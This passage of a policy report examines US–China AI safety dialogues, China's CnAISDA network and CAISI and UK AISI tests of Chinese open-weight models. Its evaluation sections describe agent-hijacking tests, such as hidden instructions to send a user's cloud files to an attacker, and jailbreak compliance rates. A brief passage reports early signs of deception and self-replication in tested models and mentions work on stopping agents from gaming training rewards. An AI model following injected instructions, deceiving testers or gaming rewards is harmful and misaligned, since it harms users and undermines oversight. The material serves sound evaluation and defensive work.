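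The US–China dialogue on the digital economy held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025. Its Chinese delegation included an AI strategy researcher, the executive secretary of the national semiconductor association and a professor of trade policy, a different group from those at IDAIS. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), the participants still shared some of IDAIS's concerns. They wanted a high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading laboratories and safety experts, protected from changes in the wider US–China relationship. They also proposed that neither country attack the other's AI data centres.

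This group noticed a vocabulary problem that affects every such meeting. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, while Americans who talk about AI security tend to mean cyber operations, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants therefore considered compatible test methods a more realistic near-term goal than a single standard.

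Track 1.5 meetings include more officials but seem to cover AI in less depth. In August 2026, Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, in Beijing for the third round of a dialogue that began in 2023. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists AI on the agenda alongside political trust and trade.

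Some exchanges take place in larger international projects. Three Chinese scientists helped oversee the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired after Bletchley. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of its writers and also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Singapore held its second scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has contributors from Huawei, Fudan University and the Japan AI Safety Institute. Projects like these have an advantage over a two-day dialogue because their authors must agree in detail on what the evidence shows.

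### How Chinese experts built CnAISDA

The clearest product of these contacts is CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Singer and his co-authors studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and party documents.

They trace its origins to the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Britain had invited China despite controversy, and Chinese attendees were there when Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI safety institutes. In June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research centre, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject of such institutes on a panel, and several Chinese panellists said they would like China to have one. Foreign warnings that year about the new international network added to the pressure to create one.

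Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up rival institutions, and websites appeared, purportedly representing a Chinese safety institute. In September 2024, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". There was no announcement for months, until CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

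Singer and colleagues single out Zeng, Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, as the association's builders. All four had signed at least two of the first three IDAIS statements. In an article about the launch, Fu, the association's public champion, challenged Bengio's warnings about open-weight models and argued that their openness makes problems easier to find.

The association's address and phone number are at Tsinghua. Its other members include BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. A more surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, an MIIT body with little connection to AI. It may provide administrative support, or represent industrial development in a group with many people concerned with safety.

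CnAISDA is a network because this structure let the government support several competing groups without choosing between them, and join international discussions without imposing new requirements on Chinese developers. Canada, France and India had also spread the work across existing organisations. When the study came out in June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's website existed only in English. The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order.

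Its standing with the government was also unclear. The same three researchers report in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that an official of the economic planning ministry has since confirmed that the government backs it.

A foreign institute therefore needs more than one Chinese counterpart. CnAISDA can host a panel, send a well-connected speaker and pass a message to people who advise the State Council, but it was not set up to run joint model tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and BAAI do test models, but none of them speaks for the country.

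The association's members have since taken on more of the domestic work. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, now chairs a national group on AI safety standards, whose vice-chairs come from bodies including CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. According to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations, CAICT also runs its own safety assessments, which companies can register for voluntarily. A foreign tester would probably get more practical work done with Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT than with the association they belong to.

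### Does China take frontier risk seriously?

Speeches are the weakest evidence. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects them. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. The collection includes Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning in Davos about reckless competition between countries. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

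MIRI chose these quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they can't tell us how typical they are. Several come from speeches to foreign audiences, where concern about AI costs nothing and makes a good impression. Many of the others come from Zeng, Yao and Xue, whose views nobody doubts. (MIRI also dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months late.)

A Politburo session in April 2025 is better evidence, because its main audience was the party itself. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, but set no date for them. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority, because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

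Company promises are slightly stronger evidence, since others can check them. In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by MIIT, released safety commitments signed by seventeen companies (sixteen in some accounts), including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The text closely resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from around the world made at the Seoul summit that May. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks that set out risk thresholds and the measures they would take if they reached one.

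Compliance has been poor. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed in Paris in February 2025. Later that year, AI Frontiers reported that none of the three had fulfilled them and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The article left open whether the seventeen companies were keeping their domestic promises. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, companies repeated those promises under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more about frontier risks. DeepSeek did not take part in this second round, and nobody outside seems to know why. Thirteen companies signed further commitments on agents in February 2026, according to Concordia AI. These new signatures are weak evidence of progress, because the earlier commitments have produced so little that others can inspect.

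Concordia AI published its *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* in July 2026, and its database of Chinese safety papers shows output rising from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. *Nathan Goes to China*, the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution's account of a visit, describes a meeting where the speakers named research hubs in Berkeley and London as their models. The work presented there credited Western groups such as METR and Apollo Research. The publication figures show that China's research community takes the subject seriously, since research takes money and people. They are less informative about companies, because a university paper doesn't change how DeepSeek trains its next model, and because a growing field produces more papers on every topic.

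Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025 by publishing a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The framework describes how a developer should monitor and manage frontier risks. The two organisations then used it to test about 20 models from developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The testers found non-trivial risks that models would help with weapons, and early signs of deception and self-replication. Models trained to reason at length were more capable but less safe. Clark noted how similar the findings were to Western ones, and the laboratory used Inspect, the UK AISI's testing software.

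A state-backed laboratory published unfavourable results about Chinese companies' models, which matters more than another statement from Yao. But the laboratory's framework does not bind any of those companies.

The best evidence would be changes in what developers test, publish or release, and some had appeared by autumn 2026. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter for September and October record a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's work on stopping agents from gaming their training rewards, and curbs on offensive cyber use of Moonshot's Kimi. These steps required the companies to give something up, although a staged release can also have commercial reasons. In May, Concordia's monitoring of models found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

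In April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions also issued measures requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). The registration rules for chatbots don't cover in-house development, so the committees could fill an important gap by reviewing research before it reaches the public. How much of that gap they fill will depend on which projects they reject.

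Some groups in China are clearly serious about frontier risk, especially the state-backed laboratories and the experts connected to Tsinghua. Developers seem to take misuse more seriously than they did in 2024, but their concern about loss of control seems to have grown little. The documents show real concern in the central government, but it puts development first when development and safety conflict. AI Frontiers reached a similar view in 2025 and added that the Chinese safety field was far less mature than the American one.

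### What unofficial talks have changed

Foreign contact shaped CnAISDA, since it was built as a counterpart to the British and American institutes. Its launch document also contains ideas that the scientists had discussed in Venice five months earlier, such as early warning thresholds for dangerous systems.

The domestic safety commitments are another fairly clear case, because their text follows the Seoul commitments so closely. The use of Inspect in Shanghai is a third. In all three cases, Chinese organisations adapted a foreign idea without having to negotiate an agreement. Singer and his co-authors call this diffusion and think it may prove more resilient than rigid international frameworks.

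The effect of IDAIS itself is harder to isolate. Wei Kai of CAICT signed the Shanghai statement, appears among CnAISDA's leaders, chairs a working group of the industry alliance and is a vice-chair of the new standards group. If a dialogue persuades him of an idea, he could bring it to these bodies directly, but we can't show that this has happened with any particular idea. The alliance had published its commitments seven months before he signed in Shanghai, and he would probably hold most of these posts without IDAIS.

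There is even less evidence that unofficial talks brought the governments together. The two presidents agreed in May 2026 to start an official AI dialogue, after a two-year freeze. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former American official says Beijing had earlier moved from a "cold shoulder" to talks under President Biden because it came to see that the world expected leadership from the two strongest countries and that talking had little downside. The Carnegie study similarly attributes the government's support for CnAISDA mainly to a wish to take part in global discussions. Leaders may have made these decisions for reasons of status, while scientists supplied the content.

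The scientists have had less success with their larger requests. Participants at the Beijing meeting asked for a ban on systems that can improve themselves, and two years later the London participants were still asking governments to replace voluntary promises with law.

### Objections to the talks

The participants are a selected group. The organisers invite people who already worry about catastrophic risk, and Yao signed all of the first four statements. The affiliations listed for those four include Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, OpenAI or Google. Agreement among the participants therefore doesn't show that China and the West agree. The Carnegie study describes CnAISDA's circle as a minority within Chinese AI policy. The selection matters less if the aim is to develop ideas rather than measure opinion, because a minority with good proposals can become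 influential after an accident.

A second complaint is that the talks don't reach decision-makers. The IDAIS scientists did meet senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and the organisers say the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". But the organisers don't name the officials, and one would expect any host to be politely enthusiastic. Xue's role as an adviser to the State Council probably matters more than these meetings, because he remains in place after the foreign scientists leave.

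McGuire doubts that access would help. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He would keep the official dialogue narrow and use export controls to put maximum pressure on China. If he is right, no scientists' statement will lead to a treaty that China keeps. But diffusion doesn't depend on good faith between governments. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, can use British testing software for its own reasons.

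The most serious objection in Washington is that technical cooperation could leak know-how and accidentally improve China's dual-use capabilities, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Some American policymakers have proposed laws to restrict joint AI research. In March 2025 the Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but what counts as non-commercial is unclear in a subject like AI, so cautious researchers avoid contact.

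The danger of a dialogue depends on what participants share. Chinese developers can already read published safety research, and The Cognitive Revolution reports that a large Chinese technology company runs an agent that reviews American AI safety discussion every day and files a report on it. A meeting about published papers therefore adds little to what they know, but one about how to get the strongest performance out of a model could add a lot.

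Human rights groups raise a different concern. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research finding that political requirements are increasingly embedded in China's technical standards for generative AI. A foreigner who endorses a joint "AI safety" standard could therefore also be endorsing tests for political loyalty. Agreements can avoid this fairly simply by naming the risk, such as help with making a pathogen, and leaving out the word "safety".

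### Whom to approach and what to share

Researchers who want to work with Chinese colleagues should choose the organisation by the task.

- For a formal invitation, a panel or a message to policy advisers, go to CnAISDA through Tsinghua.
- For comparing test methods, go to Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT. Zhou's standards group is the place to raise mutual recognition of results, but its vice-chairs include the public security ministry's researchers, so a visitor should assume that the security services will hear what is said.
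- For introductions and a view of the field, Concordia AI knows both sides and publishes in English.
- American researchers should take legal advice before any technical exchange with BAAI. Singapore has worked with BAAI on adversarial testing, so a researcher there may have more freedom.

Meeting in Singapore or another third country also avoids some visa problems, which the American and Chinese participants in the digital economy dialogue listed as an obstacle.

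The safest topics are those where each side benefits from the other's competence and nobody learns how to build a stronger model or weapon. Definitions are a good place to start, given the confusion over *anquan*. Researchers can also share published benchmarks, the structure of a safety framework, ways to report test results so others can compare them, and examples of models deceiving their testers. Inspect is a useful precedent because anyone can download it, so Britain loses nothing when a Chinese laboratory uses it.

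Screening orders for synthetic DNA is another promising subject. The London signatories made it an immediate priority, and NTI's separate *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* lists Yao, Zeng and Concordia's Brian Tse alongside Western biosecurity experts. Each country is safer if the other's suppliers refuse to make a pathogen, and a company can explain its screening procedure in general terms without publishing the list of sequences it looks for.

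Researchers should not share model weights, unpublished training methods, unpatched software flaws, or working techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. They also should not share the detailed questions in a test of biological weapons knowledge, since a good test contains some of that knowledge. The London scientists wanted to restrict such data to vetted users in every country, including their own.

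Evaluation methods are harder to share safely. A description of what a test measures is harmless, but the tools and prompts that draw out a model's best performance on hacking tasks will also improve a hacker's results. Two institutes could instead agree on the test's design, run it separately on their own models, and exchange only the scores and the known sources of error. Each would have to rely partly on the other's honesty, which is a modest weakness when scientists are comparing methods rather than enforcing a treaty.

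## Testing Chinese models from outside

Foreign governments can test an open-weight model without Beijing's agreement, because they can run it on their own hardware. CAISI, the US testing body, has published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu since 2025. In July 2026, its counterpart, UK AISI, published its first analysis of how far open models trail closed ones on cyberattacks.

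### How a test works

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the testing procedure. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used Zhipu's recommended settings and the compressed version that Zhipu seems to serve to customers. It then reproduced two of Zhipu's published benchmark results to check that a setup error wasn't lowering the scores.

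For tasks that require an agent, CAISI used Inspect, the British testing software, and gave every model the same limit on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The limit matters because a model that can make more attempts usually solves more tasks.

A developer that hosts its own model can see a tester's questions, change the model between tests, or cut off the tester's access. With a local copy, CAISI can keep its questions private and repeat a test on exactly the same model a year later. Researchers can also study the model's internals or retrain it to stop refusing requests. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, so its safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

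A local copy lacks any filters that the developer adds to its own service. CAISI warns that tests through Zhipu's or DeepSeek's service could give different results, especially on security. CAISI's findings therefore apply best to companies that host GLM-5.2 themselves.

Testing a model without its weights can limit what testers learn, as it did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI assessed the model in July 2026, before Moonshot had released the weights. The model's hosting setup limited them to a few cyber tests, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the others. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

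Outside testing of this kind depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models' weights. Alibaba already keeps some models closed, and Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions that could close more.

### What CAISI found

CAISI's first published evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks. One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance. That November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

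DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in spring 2026, and CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The cost comparison had changed by then, with V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

The table gives scores, in percent, from the later GLM-5.2 assessment, which covers four of the relevant models. Only the scores for ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, come from the V4 evaluation.

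| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level maths (OTIS-AIME) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench, private) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
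| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 32 (estimated) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | – | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46 | – | 79 | – |

The Chinese models almost match the American ones on maths and science questions, but all the models now score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. On PortBench, which developers have not seen, the Chinese models score little more than half as much as the American ones.

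CAISI combines results like these using item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI measures the lag by finding when American models reached V4's level, which GPT-5 did in August 2025.

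Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the joint cyber tests but was well behind the best American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome of an exploit, while the best American models did so in an average of 20 of 41 tasks. But in one of ten attempts it completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with an attack path, so this is evidence of a danger to small, badly defended organisations rather than to well-defended ones such as banks.

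### Are Chinese models easier to hijack?

The 2025 evaluation's most widely applicable warning was about agent hijacking, which CAISI defines as placing malicious instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or website, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login credentials.

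CAISI had earlier extended AgentDojo, a public framework for testing agents, with tasks of this kind. Testers give the agent an ordinary job, hide an attacker's instruction in the material for that job, and count how often the agent follows the instruction. One hidden instruction was to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, and another was to email everyone the user had a meeting with and include a link that an attacker could control.

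NIST's announcement gives the ratio of 12 without the underlying rates. A ratio of 12 could mean 60 percent versus 5 percent, or 6 percent versus 0.5 percent, and a company choosing a model would treat these two cases very differently. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from local weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the ratio does not describe DeepSeek's own app.

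CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with a private benchmark called HijackEval. The model acts as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and an attacker tries to get it to carry out one of four malicious tasks. For each combination of task and route, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and then measured its success on another set. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

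CAISI also used a program that keeps searching for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. Developers can train against public attacks most easily, so the tailored attacks are probably a better guide to what a determined criminal could do.

Results from newer models therefore weaken the 2025 finding but don't reverse it. In late 2026, it would be wrong to say that Chinese models in general are 12 times easier to hijack. But the improvement doesn't show that DeepSeek has fixed its models, because GLM-5.2 comes from a different company and CAISI may have used a different test than in 2025.

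Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, shows a similar change. In 2025 R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests even under the best of 30 public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured how willingly and in how much detail the models answered the biology questions, but not whether the answers were correct.

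### How many months behind?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the closed frontier in July 2026. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically trained novices to ones for specialists with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The second kind used simulated networks such as The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro was more than seven months behind there, since it did worse than Sonnet 4.5,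 which was seven months older and not a frontier model for cyber even at release. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

The institute warns that these results don't support inferences about other capabilities. It also did not assume that open models would soon match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It is concerned about how much time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Price also affects how dangerous a weaker model is. At list prices, one full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the same money.

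The best-known estimate for general ability comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch measured an average gap of 8 index points. If the frontier rises by about 15 points a year, that gap would take 6.4 months to close, while a four-month lag would correspond to only 5 points (15 × 4/12). The difference comes mostly from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. It resamples the benchmark scores many times and counts the open model as level with an older closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the lag grows to six months,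 close to the 6.4 months implied by the 8-point gap. The six-month figure is therefore the better one for estimating when an open model is clearly as good.

The categories "open" and "Chinese" also overlap only partly. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are American models with open weights, France's Mistral publishes open models, and several of Alibaba's Qwen models are closed. In early April 2026 the closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on Epoch's index, slightly above Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 at 148.2, although the margins of error overlap. Epoch's estimate can be used as a rough figure for China because the leading open models in those months were Chinese. It could no longer be used that way if Chinese companies closed their best models or an American company released a much stronger open one.

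The choice of benchmark can change the answer even more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included tests the developer could not have trained on, V4 appeared to lag by eight months. Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones.

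yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, and found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind. The page points out that this measures how long ago a closed model reached the same score, while the best closed model of the day, at 60 points against GLM-5.2's 51, was well ahead.

| Estimate | Models | What it measures | Months behind |
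|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some private tests | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models | General index | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | about 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks; simulated networks | 4; just under 7 |

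The gap narrowed in the British estimates for cyber but widened slightly in Epoch's estimates for general ability. Most later estimates of the gap are larger. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch report that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could reach nine months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on one visual reasoning test, assembling furniture from photographs.

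By late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index and the leading American model 65. 

In November, VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reported that Chinese open models still trailed their American rivals in Artificial Analysis' new tests. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and the tests it added lowered the Chinese models' standing somewhat, so comparing these figures with June's can't establish a slowdown. The lag alone also can't show whether chip controls are working, because it also depends on access to American models' outputs and the pace of American progress.

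### Chinese tests of the same models

Chinese organisations also test many of these models, but their results are hard to compare with the foreign ones. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, now at version 2.0. In May 2026 the platform recorded an improvement in misuse safeguards, which is consistent with what CAISI measured in GLM-5.2 two months later. The platform's finding on loss of control can't be compared with CAISI's report, which covers only capabilities, hijacking and misuse.

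CAICT's safety assessments are voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay away. A good average among participants would therefore be weak evidence about the industry as a whole. CAISI and UK AISI, by contrast, choose which open models to test.

China's registration standard measures something different, so a model could in principle reach its 90 percent pass mark and still comply with nearly every malicious request once someone uses a jailbreak. R1-0528 complied that often when jailbroken in CAISI's test. On politics, the two countries' criteria conflict directly. CAISI faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models, while Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold the Core Socialist Values.

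### Are a rival's tests partisan?

Critics have good reason to suspect CAISI's motives. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess "adversary AI systems". When the 2025 evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. This control over publication would also let officials release results when it suits them.

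The tests look fairer than the press release. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4's results. It used a prompt from Zhipu for the maths tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. It also published findings that helped the Chinese companies, such as V4's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. UK AISI ran its own short tasks and matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to the same American model as CAISI did. The two institutes work closely together, so the confirmation is not fully independent, but it makes a rigged result much less likely.

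In its security and safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI left the American companies' external filters on but gave the Chinese models none. This matches what a business gets if it hosts GLM-5.2 itself without adding protection, but the choice deserves more criticism than it has received because it compares a complete product with a bare model. Running the Chinese models both with and without a standard filter would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

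The British team made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

Non-government tests help too, though they don't always agree with government ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the frontier on capability but far behind on safety. That is a harsher assessment than CAISI's, which was mixed.

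### What would make the results more credible

Publishing methods lets critics check the work. CAISI has released its additions to AgentDojo and explained its statistical model. A laboratory in Shanghai can download the same GLM-5.2 weights and rerun the public benchmarks, but it can't rerun PortBench or HijackEval, which CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train on them. As a compromise, CAISI could reasonably publish sample questions and the scoring rules, and let a third party such as Singapore's institute inspect the rest.

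Joint tests also catch mistakes before publication. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared a week after the model's release, so proposals for a government assessment within 72 hours look ambitious but not unrealistic. The United States and nine other governments already share evaluation methods. But a test by two allies won't persuade many people in Beijing. CAISI or UK AISI could invite Shanghai AI Laboratory to test GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss using an agreed design. Both sides already have the weights, so they would only need to exchange the design and the scores. The most capable American models would be harder to include because they are closed and their developers would have to agree.

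Mutual recognition would go further, since each government would accept the other's results instead of repeating the test. This would save developers work and could speed up warnings about a dangerous model, but it would require much closer agreement on procedure than exists now. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint assessment published the same month. A difference that small hardly matters in a ranking, but it could decide whether a model passes a fixed threshold. Governments would have to agree on the model version, tools, token budget and margin of error before they could rely on each other's results. They would also have to leave out political content, and could start with a narrow question such as whether a model can complete a specified network attack.

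## Export controls on chips and the rise of DeepSeek

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American AI chips can be sold to China. It has rewritten the rules almost every year since October 2022, often because someone had found a loophole in the previous version. Over that period, DeepSeek became China's best-known AI developer. Opponents of the controls cite its models as proof that the controls failed, while supporters say its shortage of chips shows that they work.

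### How the controls grew

The 2022 rules covered advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The rules applied to a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, therefore reduced the speed at which its H100 exchanged data with other chips and sold the modified version to China as the H800. The H800 could do the same AI calculations, but large groups of them worked together less efficiently.

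A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link-speed test with a limit on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H800 performs roughly 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16), well above the limit of 4,800. A second measure, performance per square millimetre of silicon, stops designers from splitting one large chip into several small ones that each stay under the TPP limit.

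Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total processing performance (TPP) of only about 2,400 but very fast memory. The low TPP made it poor for training models, but the fast memory made it good for running them to answer users, because the chip has to read a model's parameters from memory to generate each token.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a clear long-term expansion of the controls despite several reversals. The table lists the main steps.

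| Date | What Washington did | Gap or reason | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for top AI chips and chipmaking tools | First broad controls of this kind | Complaint to the World Trade Organization |
| October 2023 | Measured processing power instead of link speed | The H800 | Licences for graphite exports |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and more tools | China could still buy parts for its own AI chips | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
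| January 2025 | Made chip factories vet the companies whose designs they produce | A Taiwanese factory's chips had turned up in a Huawei processor | Official protest |
| April–August 2025 | Blocked the H20, then allowed it for a share of revenue | The H20 was under the 2023 limits | Officials questioned Nvidia about backdoors and discouraged purchases |
| January 2026 | Allowed H200 sales case by case | Policy reversal | Held up most deliveries |
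| November 2026 | Restricted rental of chips abroad | Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy | Threat of countermeasures |

In January 2025 the Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Allies and industry protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

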